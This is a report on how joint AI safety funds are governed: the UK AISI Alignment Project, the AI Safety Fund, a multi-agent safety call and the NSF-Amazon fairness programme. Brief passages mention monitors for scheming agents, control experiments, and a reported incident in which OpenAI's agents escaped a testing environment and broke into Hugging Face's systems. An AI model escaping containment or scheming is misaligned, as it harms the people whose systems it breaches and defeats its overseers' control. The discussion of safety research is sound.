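Shah might find, for instance, that a supervision method one of the funding companies relies on fails a tenth of the time. If AISI is paying for the project, Shah has to meet the standard reporting rules. If that company is paying, Shah and anyone who later reads the paper need to know what its agreement requires. There may be good reasons to delay a paper, such as giving a developer time to fix a weakness that criminals could exploit. But a general rule protecting the right to publish, with a short and specific exception for security,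 would have protected researchers more than case-by-case decisions.

At least one team has published without obvious difficulty. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) is about a technique that OpenAI has also studied, in which developers try to instil good behaviour between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and its final tuning. The researchers thanked the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving for grants (AISI allows a second funder if applicants declare it). They did not name a member of the coalition, so the paper is not evidence of how a company's own publication terms work in practice.

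### Payment and control during the project

AISI pays grants monthly in arrears, after the researchers have reported on their progress. Shah's £400,000 comes to £25,000 a month, which the university must spend before claiming it back. If each payment takes a month to arrive, the university is out of pocket by £25,000 to £50,000 throughout the project. A university can easily afford that, but a three-person nonprofit may not. AISI said it might make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

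Foreign applicants also bear exchange-rate risk. They must convert their budgets into pounds at the rate on the day they apply, and AISI pays in pounds. If the pound then falls by 5% against the Canadian dollar, a Canadian team with a £400,000 grant loses the equivalent of £20,000.

AISI expects a typical project to have a monthly call with its sponsor. If a team can't finish, the funder may stop paying or ask for part of the money back, and if Shah moves to another university, the agreement ends. These conditions are ordinary for a public grant, but they give whoever signs the agreement some control over the project after selection, because each month's payment depends on an acceptable report. A company that signed an agreement with similar terms would have that control too, however independent the selection panel was.

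### Investment in start-ups

The terms would have been quite different if Shah had founded a company instead of joining a university. For-profit applicants face further conditions that depend on the funder, according to The Alignment Project's entry on the government's grants website. British subsidy rules may also exclude a business that has received more than £315,000 of a certain kind of public support in three financial years.

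The AI Security Institute (AISI) told for-profit applicants that they might receive venture capital instead of a grant. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes one of the backers, the Safe AI Fund, as a Silicon Valley venture firm. AISI set no standard price or size for these investments and left the details for later.

If Shah's university finds that its supervision method doesn't work, a grant-maker has still paid for useful knowledge, but an investor in a start-up selling the method could lose the whole investment. AISI expected venture-backed start-ups to have additional concerns about commercial or sensitive information when they published, and the risk to investors is one obvious reason. However, AISI described all 60 of its first awards as grants, so the investment side of the fund may have played little part in the first round.

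### The advisers and their ties

Seven outside experts advise the fund. Three are academics with no obvious connection to a company in the coalition or to a known grantee: the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser at Berkeley, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln at Boston University and the cognitive scientist Marcelo Mattar at New York University. Going by the official lists, the same is true of Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other three are Yoshua Bengio, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind.

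The organisations behind the fund have described the advisers' role in different ways. The UK government wrote at the launch that they guided the project, but in February 2026 it wrote that they led it. UK AISI wrote on the project's website that they guided its "direction and research focus", and Schmidt Sciences (2025) referred to its "strategy and vision". These descriptions all suggest that the advisers influence the fund's priorities. None of the organisations says that they vote on individual grants, and AISI doesn't mention them in its account of the selection procedure.

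Bengio, who founded LawZero, has the most direct tie to a grantee. AISI disclosed this when it announced the grant, but did not say whether he stayed out of the decision. An adviser who helps set a fund's direction and then wins a grant from it has a conflict of interest to manage, even if he never sees a competing application. LawZero may well have won on merit, since Bengio is one of the best-known researchers in the field and an AI system without aims of its own is the sort of ambitious idea the fund wanted.

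Bengio's tie is to LawZero, a nonprofit, so it is not a case of company influence, but it does show how few people work in this field. Schmidt Sciences, a backer of the fund, disclosed that it had also supported safety research by two of the fund's advisers, Bengio and Kolter. It may also support some of the projects competing for the fund's money. A fund that excluded everyone with such ties would struggle to find good advisers.

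Kolter was on OpenAI's board when the project launched in July 2025, Transformer reported. OpenAI became a backer the following February. The UK government press release that announced OpenAI's £5.6 million also listed Kolter as an adviser but gave only his university post, so readers could not tell from it that he had been on OpenAI's board. UK AISI's page of advisers still listed only his university post in June 2026. A company director has a legal duty to the company, so if Kolter was still on the board in February 2026, he owed a duty to a major contributor while advising on how the fund should develop.

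That doesn't mean Kolter influenced where the money went. The fund had set its priorities and received its applications before OpenAI joined, and he was a prominent AI security researcher in his own right. Mentioning his board seat in the official list would have resolved most of the problem.

The UK government listed Levine as a research scientist at Google DeepMind in February 2026. By June, UK AISI listed her as a visiting research scientist there, with "TBC" (to be confirmed) next to her name, so her title or her place on the board may have been unsettled. If Levine advises on the fund's priorities, a developer's researcher has a voice in the fund although the developer is not a listed backer. A company may therefore have some influence without contributing money, and turning down its money wouldn't necessarily remove that influence.

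AISI's guidance to applicants has one sentence on conflicts of interest, stating that AISI would consider them from the review of expressions of interest onwards "to ensure fair assessment". The guidance doesn't define a conflict, or specify who has to declare one and whether that person must then leave the discussion. The ban on sponsors joining the panel is much more precise but covers only sponsors. AISI may have applied more detailed internal rules to everyone involved. If so, it could publish them and say who took part in the decision on LawZero.

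## Two other designs: the AI Safety Fund and the multi-agent safety call

A government institute runs the Alignment Project. The AI Safety Fund has no government money, and an association of AI companies that includes the fund's four corporate donors now administers it. The multi-agent safety call of June 2026 has a public agency among its five backers, but a philanthropy handles the applications.

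### Where the AI Safety Fund came from

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund on 25 October 2023, together with four philanthropic donors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial commitments at over $10 million but did not give any donor's share. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) put the total at $12 million.

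No government paid into the fund, but the US government had some influence on it. Earlier in 2023, the four companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models. The Forum described the fund as an important part of keeping that pledge. The companies may therefore have given some of the money to keep a political promise, and it is hard to know how much they would have given without it.

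The pledge also fits the fund's original aim, which was mainly to support new tests of dangerous capabilities and better methods of red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). This is narrower than alignment research. A test may show that a model would help somebody grow a dangerous virus, but developers still have to work out how to train a model that wouldn't.

### Two rounds of grants

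The AI Safety Fund invited researchers to its first round instead of holding an open competition. In the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund's administrator called the recipients "solicited grantees" and said the fund would pay only for research on models already in use. Twelve recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each. They worked on biological safety tests, ways to deal with dangerous capabilities, and the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

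Two of these grants produced tests for biological risk, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* described in June 2025. The research group SecureBio wrote 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images, to test whether a model can help someone whose virus experiment has gone wrong. That kind of troubleshooting normally takes experience, so a model that is good at it could significantly help an attacker. SecureBio made the questions available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academics. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, arranged by the steps an attacker would have to take. Nemesys had not yet released the prompts because reviewers were still checking whether publishing them would be dangerous.

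For its second round, the fund held open competitions, with calls on biosecurity and cybersecurity in November 2024 and one on AI agents and synthetic media in December. Projects could last up to a year and cost up to $600,000, or $500,000 under the December call. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, more than 100 teams applied and 11 received grants, which totaled just over $5.2 million and averaged about $473,000. Roughly one in ten applicants succeeded, a slightly higher rate than at the Alignment Project.

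Four of the 11 recipients are universities. Morgan State University is comparing people who do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is measuring the hacking risks of agents that can operate a computer. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting proteins that mimic biological threats, and the University of Toronto is studying how AI agents regulate one another through sanctions. Among the other recipients, Apollo Research is doing the work closest to alignment in the strict sense. It is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues aims its users did not give it. The monitors are "black box", meaning that they use only the agent's visible behaviour and not the model's internal workings.

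SecureBio and Nemesys Insights won grants in both rounds, so a fund meant to expand the field gave two of its 11 open-competition grants to organisations it had already funded. The two may simply have done good work the first time, and few groups can write tests about biological weapons.

The AI Safety Fund's calls closed on 20 and 31 January 2025. The Forum awarded the grants in November and announced them on 11 December, more than ten months after the calls closed. The Alignment Project took about five months from its deadline to its announcement, with roughly eight times as many applications. The AI Safety Fund lost its administrator halfway through, which probably caused part of the delay.

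### The change of administrator

The Meridian Institute, which has no AI models of its own, ran the fund's calls and grants for the first year and a half, advised by a committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grant-makers. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals for cybersecurity research, stated that the fund "is independent of its funders" and that critical views of the funders would not rule a proposal out. The fund repeated this in its other two calls. It also linked to a conflict-of-interest policy and a template of the grant agreement, so applicants could read the terms before writing a proposal. The AI Safety Fund, the older of the two funds, is better on this point than the Alignment Project, which left the terms of its other funders open.

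The fund was never fully separate from the companies. Meridian Institute, its administrator, said in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) that it would partner with the Forum and draw on the expertise of its member companies. The fund did not say how many committee members came from companies or whether those members voted on grants. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) for biosecurity recommended one paper from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and its *RFP* (2024) for AI agents recommended another from OpenAI. These recommendations are weak evidence of influence, because the reading lists also included plenty of work by academics and independent institutes, and the companies had published some of the main early studies.

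In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. In a notice preserved in an unofficial copy of its home page, the AI Safety Fund presented this as an improvement, praising the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. The Forum had described the fund as "administered independently" before the change, but its page now says it manages the fund directly.

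The Forum, which now runs the fund, has a board of six members, one each from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund's four corporate donors therefore have four of the six seats, and its philanthropic donors have none. Most of the members work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

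Applicants lost some protection from the companies' influence when the Forum took over from Meridian. Suppose that a university team wants $400,000 to test whether the safety filters of two member companies fail in languages other than English. The Meridian staff who would have handled the proposal did not report to either company, though they had some reason to please donors who might pay for another round. Forum staff report to a board on which both companies sit. Even if the companies never interfered, a cautious employee might prefer a less awkward project.

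The team's proposal, which describes an unpublished method for breaking the two companies' filters, would also now go to the companies' own association, the Forum. If the Forum passed the method on, the companies could fix those weaknesses before the study began. The public would benefit, but the study would no longer measure how good the filters had been when millions of people were using them. The Forum may well have rules against sharing proposals, but it did not mention any when it announced the new grants.

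Second-round applicants had applied to a fund that described itself as independent of its funders, but after the change, the funders' association announced the results. It is unclear who chose the winners. According to the transfer notice, the Forum would "share" the outcomes, which suggests Meridian might already have made some or all of the decisions. But the Forum wrote in its annual report that it had awarded the grants itself.

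The Forum described the selection publicly in a single sentence, saying that the 11 projects came from over 100 competitive proposals "through a rigorous review process". Meridian had published eight criteria for the round, including the project's likely impact, its plan for peer review and the openness of its results. The Forum did not name the reviewers or say whether it used the same reviewers and criteria. Nor did it explain whether the advisory committee, the conflict-of-interest policy and the promise to critics still applied.

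The fund seems willing to support research that could embarrass its donors. A study of agents' hacking abilities or a monitor for scheming could easily reveal problems with a donor's model. This is somewhat reassuring, but the fund had set the second round's subjects before Meridian announced its closure, so the round is weak evidence of what the Forum would choose to investigate. Outsiders also cannot compare the 11 winning proposals with the 90 or more that failed.

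The Forum has already given an independent board control over one sensitive decision. With Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, it is paying for a large laboratory study of whether AI helps beginners carry out a biological procedure. One group has access to a leading model and the other only to the internet. The board, made up of biosafety and national security experts, will review the results before publication and determine whether and when they come out. It is meant to stop dangerous information from spreading, not to protect the study from its sponsors. Still, the Forum could set up a similar board to choose the AI Safety Fund's grants, which would replace most of what the fund lost with Meridian.

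### The money that is left

The Forum says the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" aimed at urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. It has not said how much remains. The two rounds cost about $9.2 million, which leaves $2.8 million if the fund raised $12 million, or about $800,000 if it raised only slightly more than $10 million. The Forum also says in its annual report that it allocated more than $10 million through the fund, which would leave less than $2 million of a $12 million total. The $800,000 or so allocated beyond the two rounds could be administration costs or other grants. The balance would pay for between two and six more grants of the average second-round size.

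In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed only two rounds and gave no date for another. Small, well-defined projects can be a sensible use of a small balance, and an organisation can commission a missing test quickly. But under the present arrangement, an organisation whose board consists entirely of company employees decides which bottlenecks are urgent, and the plan does not mention an open call. The fund's founders had hoped to bring more people into the field, but with no new contributions announced, the fund seems to be running down.

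### The multi-agent safety call

The newest of these programmes deals with interactions between AI agents from different organisations. If a thousand shops each used an agent to set prices, every agent might pass its own safety tests, yet together they might learn to keep prices high without any shop asking for it. The call's organisers describe such settings as "multi-principal", because the agents act for different people or firms and nobody is in charge of all of them.

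Google DeepMind announced the multi-agent safety call in June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the British nonprofit Cooperative AI Foundation, with support from Google.org. Schmidt Sciences manages the applications. Google DeepMind's announcement lists the amount as "up to $10 million", while the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists it as $10 million. Neither gives the amount each funder is contributing, so Google could be paying for most of the programme or a small part.

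For *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents* (2026), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven asked Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's safety and alignment research, what the funders hoped to achieve. Shah replied that they wanted to get research started outside tech companies, because academics can look further ahead and work on things that companies don't prioritize. He also said that multi-agent safety isn't really a field yet and that the company would like it to be one. Heaven pointed out that $10 million is tiny compared with the budgets of Google DeepMind's own research teams.

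The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out two tiers of grants, and researchers could apply for either or both. Tier 1 offers up to $300,000 for exploratory work and pilot studies, and Tier 2 offers $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious projects. Grants in both tiers last one to two years. The full $10 million would pay for, for example, five Tier 2 grants and 16 Tier 1 grants at the maximum amounts.

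Under the multi-agent call, for-profit companies cannot lead a project, though they may join one led by a university or nonprofit. The call also excludes commercial product development. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project both accept some for-profit applicants.

One of its eight selection criteria is "philanthropic fit". Applicants have to show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, because of a failure in markets, incentives or coordination. A better fraud filter for an online marketplace should fail this test, since the marketplace already has good reason to keep fraudulent agents off its site. A method for tracing an accident through the agents of five companies should pass, because all five would benefit but each would rather another company paid for it.

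This test is a good idea, and neither of the other two funds has one as explicit. But it covers only what the market would do, not whether these funders would have paid for the research anyway. Google DeepMind knows more than the other funders about what AI companies already intend to build, so reviewers may need its help to apply the test properly. Google DeepMind could then argue, sincerely or not, that industry is already working on a subject that is awkward for the company.

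The last of the eight criteria covers "additional funder-specific considerations". The funders consider the applications together. Whichever funder pays for a project may add limits or guidance, which go into the final award documents if both sides agree. This makes the call a shared pipeline like the Alignment Project. Applicants learn who is paying and on what extra terms only after the funders have selected them.

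Schmidt Sciences is the only one of the five whose own terms appear in the rules. It caps indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, at 10%, so a university with a $1 million award can claim at most $100,000 for them. A university that needs more than that has to apply without knowing whether the cap will affect it. Schmidt Sciences usually pays one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress. Researchers keep ownership of their results unless a grant agreement specifies otherwise. The published questions and answers don't cover whether a funder may read a paper before publication, which matters most if the funder is Google DeepMind and the paper is about Google's agents.

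### Three papers by the funders

The call names three papers as its inspiration, and each comes from one of its backers:

- Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It considers the possibility that AGI will first appear as a network of specialised systems with different tools and data, none of which is generally intelligent on its own.
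- ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the thesis behind one of its research programmes, argues for infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts with one another without an intermediary.
- The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes dangers that arise only between agents, including collusion, conflict and new kinds of security weakness.

The call also cites well over a dozen earlier works, going back to 1986, many by people outside the five organisations. Even so, the three main papers show unusually clearly where the fund's questions came from. AISI also started from its own staff's research when it wrote the Alignment Project's priorities, but it is a public body with no model to sell, whereas one of the call's three main papers came from a developer. If Rohin Shah is right that the field hardly exists, the funders may simply have written much of the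 work available to cite.

The questions that follow from these papers are fairly specific. Granted AI's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), a grant directory's copy of the call, includes the full research agenda, which has four parts: realistic environments for testing groups of agents, the science of how such groups behave, the infrastructure agents use to identify and trust each other, and methods for overseeing them. On infrastructure, the funders want researchers to test and strengthen the systems already spreading. They consider replacing those systems less practical because users are quickly becoming locked in.

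The agenda also excludes work on the safety of single agents, purely conceptual or policy work, and simple game-theory models with no credible link to real agents. It leaves out technical measures against inequality in who can deploy powerful agents, which the funders call a separate agenda. A $10 million call has to leave out most things, and the funders gave reasons for their exclusions. The main question about agenda-setting is whether such choices favour the companies that help to make them.

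Applications closed in August 2026, and the organisers expected to notify applicants in the autumn. They do not appear to have announced any awards by early December. Four months is not slow compared with the other two funds. However, it is impossible to tell how the philanthropic test and the funder-specific terms worked until the winners are public.

The table compares the three programmes as their organisers have described them.

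| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Multi-agent safety call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the call | AISI, with outside advisers guiding its priorities | Under Meridian, the fund's own staff, after a first round by invitation; now the Forum | The five backers, starting from papers by three of them |
| Who selects | A panel and a board; funders may also score applications | Unnamed reviewers; the Forum awarded the second round | The backers jointly; no reviewers named |
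| Who administers | AISI, a government body | Meridian until 2025; now the Forum, an industry body | Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy |
| Who owns the results | The grantee, with a free licence to the project | Set by a grant agreement that applicants could read in advance; calls favoured open-source release | The grantee, unless a grant agreement differs |
| What is disclosed | Number of applications, all 60 projects and the advisers, but not the panel or who paid for each grant | Round totals, approximate number of second-round proposals and the second-round projects, but not the reviewers | Research agenda, criteria and Schmidt Sciences' terms, but not the funders' shares; no awards yet |

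## The view that joint funds put company money to public use

The main argument for joint funds is that company money does more good when the company isn't the only one deciding how to spend it. Geoffrey Irving made part of this argument in *Why I joined AISI* in 2024, a year before he helped to launch the Alignment Project. He wrote that most people at AI companies mean well, but market forces constantly push them to put speed ahead of caution. He also thought that safety research inside a company speeds up AI development as a whole. A public body has no product to release, so it can pay for work that may take ten years to be useful, or that might show that a product isn't ready.

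Other supporters have made the case more briefly. At the fund's launch, Anthropic's Jack Clark said that the project would bring "greater focus" to understanding AI systems. When OpenAI and Microsoft later joined, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the UK government's press office that their support would be "invaluable". Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that no organisation working alone would solve the hardest problems. None of them explained why a government institute should pick the projects. OpenAI came closest in its own announcement, which cited AISI's mandate to deal with serious AI risks and its experience of running research grants.

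### Ideas that companies neglect

OpenAI wanted outside research to be "uncorrelated", meaning that it should not fail for the same reasons as the company's own. Suppose OpenAI's main method has a 50% chance of failing on much more capable models. If an outside team develops a close variant that fails whenever the original does, the chance that both fail is still 50%. If the team's method rests on different assumptions and has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that both fail drops to 25%. Even an independent method with a 90% chance of failing would lower it to 45%. A fund may therefore do better to back a strange idea than a good variation on what companies already do.

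AISI tried to do this. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says that its staff deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". On UK AISI's page of advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser both praised the search for provable guarantees that a system is aligned. Lincoln's reason was that a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure". Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, so if a safeguard works in all but a few cases, a strong enough training process may find those few. A proof would cover every case that meets its assumptions. But applying one to a commercial model might take years, if it ever became possible, so a company has little reason to include this work in its plans.

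Nobody has tested whether AISI chose better projects than a company would have. A test would require results from both AISI's grants and a comparable set chosen by a company. The awards to economists and physicists are at least consistent with the claim that the fund looked beyond the companies' usual methods.

### One application for several funders

Charlotte Deane, who heads the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a part of UKRI, told the UK government that coordinating with the AI Security Institute (AISI) would make Britain's AI research more coherent. A joint call can also save applicants time. Suppose that the first form took three days to complete, and that without a joint call half of the 800 applicants would have applied to two more funders, spending three days on each application. The joint call would then have saved them 2,400 working days, or about 11 years of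 one researcher's time. AISI also offered to pair researchers who had no employer with an organisation that could receive the grant for them, which a small foundation might struggle to arrange.

The drawback is that a single rejection can close off several sources of money. With separate calls, an idea that AISI's reviewers disliked might still have appealed to a foundation. AISI's own staff scored the first stage, where most applications failed. But some backers kept separate programmes, so some rejected applicants may have had somewhere else to try. Schmidt Sciences, for example, had awarded more than $10 million to 27 safety projects before it joined the fund.

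### How many projects OpenAI's money added

A good project counts as a benefit of company money only if it would not have happened otherwise. At the Alignment Project's average of £450,000 a project, OpenAI's £5.6 million, or 21% of the total, would pay for about 12 of its 60 projects. On the simplest estimate, the fund would have supported about 48 projects without OpenAI.

The estimate depends on the size of the grants. The four Canadian projects that CIFAR funded cost about £90,000 each for the first year. OpenAI's money would cover 62 projects at that price, but only five at the usual maximum of £1 million. The estimate also assumes that the £27 million was all cash. If it included the AWS credits, the average cash grant was smaller and OpenAI paid for about 15 projects.

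The most important assumption is that no other donor would have stepped in. Economists call it "crowding out" when one donor's gift leads another to give less. Suppose Schmidt Sciences had been ready to add £2.8 million but decided that OpenAI's contribution made this unnecessary. OpenAI's contribution would then have increased the fund by only £2.8 million, enough for six projects.

Whether alignment research as a whole loses out depends on how the other donor, Schmidt Sciences, spends the £2.8 million. The field still gains the full £5.6 million if the money goes to Schmidt Sciences' own AI safety programme, but only half that if it goes to astrophysics, which Schmidt Sciences also funds.

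| What would have happened without OpenAI | What the other donor does instead | Gain to alignment research | Extra projects at £450,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other donor steps in | – | £5.6 million | 12 |
| Another donor gives £2.8 million | Funds other alignment research | £5.6 million | 6 in the fund, 6 elsewhere |
| Another donor gives £2.8 million | Spends it outside the field | £2.8 million | 6 |
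| Another donor gives £5.6 million | Spends it outside the field | Nothing | 0 |

### Was another donor waiting?

The best evidence that other donors would not have provided OpenAI's money is the response to the public appeal that Irving (2025) made three months before OpenAI announced its grant. Even with OpenAI's £5.6 million, the fund fell up to £5 million short of the amount Irving requested. A donor ready to replace OpenAI's contribution could have covered that shortfall, but none did. The shortfall may also have remained because AISI stopped asking once it had funded the proposals it liked best. No American public body joined either, although Transformer pointed out that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the fund's launch.

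The best evidence on the other side is Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, made months later. OpenAI's whole contribution is less than 5% of that grant, so Coefficient Giving could easily have replaced it. But that grant went to one large organisation, and Coefficient Giving may not have wanted to make a dozen more academic grants.

Philanthropic money may also have been harder to find in the winter of 2025–26 than later. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* said that the gap in capital between nonprofits and AI companies was only starting to change, and that the founders expected much more money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock market listing. If they are right, a gift like OpenAI's would add less in 2027 than it did in early 2026, because more donors could give the money instead.

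Governments can cut their funding too, if ministers see companies paying for research that taxpayers used to cover. There is little sign of this at AISI as a whole. The British government's October 2026 package for AI security included £120 million for the institute, Stan reported. But the package doesn't show how much AISI would have spent on outside alignment grants if companies had never contributed, and AISI dropped the fund's second round that year.

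Most of OpenAI's 12 or so projects probably would not have gone ahead in 2026 without its money. Some might have found another funder a year later, but that is a long delay if, as Resolution's founders believe, superintelligence could arrive within a few years. The same estimate is impossible for Anthropic and Microsoft because neither has announced an amount.

### What contributed computing is worth

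John Davies of AWS told the UK government that the company's credits would let researchers "run control experiments", which test safeguards meant to work even if an AI system tries to get round them. The £5 million of credits would come to £83,000 each if shared equally among 60 projects, but many of the projects are theoretical and need little computing. If 20 experimental teams used all the credits, each would get £250,000 of computing, which would increase the resources of a team on an average grant by more than half.

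Contributions on this scale would not let outsiders reproduce the companies' work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the cost of developing leading models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027 if that continues. The AWS credits are worth less than 1% of one such run. They are much more useful for experiments on smaller models, which most university teams can realistically attempt.

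An older survey of academics, which one of its researchers discussed with the website AIhub, suggests that the shortage of computing troubles them less than policymakers assume. Many who had little computing had already moved to topics that don't need much. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers who gave up on large experiments years ago won't complain about lacking the computers for them, even though those experiments still aren't being done.

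Other donors can also buy computing. *Model access for third parties*, a post on LessWrong from mid-2026, argued that philanthropies could probably cover even steeply rising bills if developers sold outsiders their best models without a markup. The larger problem was that in late June the strongest internal models were not for sale to the public "at any price".

### Access to models

Outside researchers have complained about access for years. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, an interview study from 2023, found that access frequently limited their research, though different fields needed different kinds of access. The complaints in 2026 were more specific. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers said they got days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often had to share one connection with other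 testers, and quickly reached its usage limit. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one researcher called companies' safeguards against hacking a "huge issue" for control research, another reported refusals even for work on toy models, and a third had no trouble. These are anecdotes, but a larger grant would not have solved any of the problems they describe.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far each of these resources can replace the others. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and the auditor's size. Access mattered most when auditors had to detect whether a developer had replaced a model's real answer. Seeing one layer of a language model's internal calculations was important for catching its lies, but seeing more layers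 added little. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than access did when auditors measured bias between two groups.

These results support the view that companies can give something that cash can't replace, but only for some research. Anybody can download the four language models used in the lie-detection test, so a university could repeat the test without a company's help. Without that help, though, it could not check whether the same detector works on the newest closed models. The study also doesn't show how valuable large computing grants are, because it measured "compute" by the size of the auditor, and the largest lie detector had only 30,000 parameters (adjustable numbers).

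Goyal and colleagues also gave an example of how little access outsiders may get. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and could not query the main model involved.

The Alignment Project did not offer its grantees anything that would fix this. Its home page lists cloud and model credits, which a philanthropy could buy. The page mentions AISI's "priority access to top models" only when describing jobs at the institute. The published offer therefore lacks the most distinctive contribution the companies could make, access to unreleased models or to the inner workings of closed ones.

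Companies can also take access away. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, by the technology journalist Ross Kelly (2026), covers reports that AISI itself would not get to test the two companies' new models. A team that loses access halfway through a two-year study may have to start again on a different model. Joint funds could reduce this risk by asking companies to guarantee access in writing for the whole project before the researchers begin.

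### Can one-off gifts sustain a field?

Critics can reasonably object that a field needs steady money, and companies in the Alignment Project have not publicly promised to give again. The fund gave students choosing a career little assurance that there would be jobs in five years. The AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that grants could pay doctoral students only while they worked on the project, and were not intended to cover a full four-year doctorate. It also refused to pay for training, because it expected teams to have the skills already. When AISI announced the awards, it said that the applications made it optimistic about what the field could achieve "with sustained support", and it promised a second round, which never opened.

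Defenders reply that a first round leaves behind a community and a tested way of giving out money. AISI now knows of hundreds of teams that want to do this work. In autumn 2025 it held a conference in London to bring newcomers together with experienced alignment researchers, which Irving hoped would lead to new lines of research. OpenAI gave AISI's "grantmaking pipeline already in motion" as a reason for contributing. Because AISI had already found and reviewed the proposals, OpenAI didn't have to build its own programme, and another donor could save the same effort.

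This reply works better for professors than for students. An economist with a permanent post can spend a year on alignment and carry on after the grant ends, while somebody on a one-year contract has to find another job. The pipeline is also losing value, since several of the people who ran it have left and the proposals date from 2025. The most useful part left is probably the 41 shortlisted proposals that weren't funded. If half of them are still worth funding, they would cost about £9 million at the average grant. A donor could start by getting the applicants' permission and a quick update of each plan, but none has announced that it will.

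Companies can make longer commitments. The News International reported that Nvidia pledged five years of computing to British universities. If OpenAI had spread its £5.6 million over the same period, it would have paid about £1.1 million a year. That would have funded only two or three average projects in the first year instead of 12, but a university could have used the money to offer a young researcher a five-year job.

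## The view that company money steers the research

The dispute over company money in joint AI funds began with research on fairness. From 2019 to 2022, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of computer science at American universities, ran a grant programme called Fairness in AI. NSF barred Amazon from choosing the projects, a stricter rule than any of the three current funds has published. Critics still expected Amazon to influence the research.

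### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

Each partner committed about $10 million. In the first call for proposals, NSF (2019) expected to make six to nine awards of $750,000 to $1.25 million, for projects of up to three years. The programme supported 21 projects in its first two rounds, according to *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*, published by Brookings, a Washington think tank. NSF (2022) then announced 13 more, which would share up to $9.5 million.

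NSF ran the peer review, and Amazon could neither take part nor observe. Amazon did not see the proposals and received only totals, such as the number of applications and how many fell into each rating category. After choosing the winners, NSF gave Amazon their names, institutions and budgets so that it could pay its share. By the third round, Amazon's employees and consultants could join a proposal only if their main job was elsewhere and they took part in that capacity (NSF, 2021).

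Amazon had more contact with the projects once they started. Each team signed a separate agreement with Amazon that could require reports, calls and site visits, though NSF told teams not to share anything confidential. Amazon's researchers could advise a team if the team agreed, and no team had to use Amazon's computers or software.

NSF's publication rules protected researchers better than the Alignment Project's do. Teams had to publish all their results promptly and could delay only to file for patents, whereas AISI decides on restrictions case by case. The software terms were more favourable to Amazon. Teams had to release their code under permissive licences, which let a company build it into a closed product. NSF generally ruled out copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share that code too. NSF and Amazon also each got a free licence to any inventions.

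Amazon's money was hard to see in NSF's public records. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* warned that the listed budgets covered only NSF's share. Thropp, writing for the trade site ExecutiveBiz, put the 2021 grants at $375,000 to $625,000, exactly half the range given in the first call. Anyone who missed the notice could have mistaken a $1 million project for a $500,000 one.

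### The objections and the reply

Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler objected in the journal *Nature* that companies "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on their own systems (reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, 2019). He wanted public money to pay for work on fair AI. Barring Amazon from picking winners did not address his objection, because he was concerned with who decides which questions matter.

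The call for proposals gave Benkler some support. NSF wrote that the programme should contribute to AI systems that are "readily accepted", and that its projects would enable "broadened acceptance" of AI. A study concluding that courts shouldn't use AI in bail decisions at all might have won a grant, but it would have fitted that goal badly. The programme also grew out of a conversation between NSF and Amazon, according to NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*. Amazon could not vote on proposals, but it had helped to create the programme and choose its subject.

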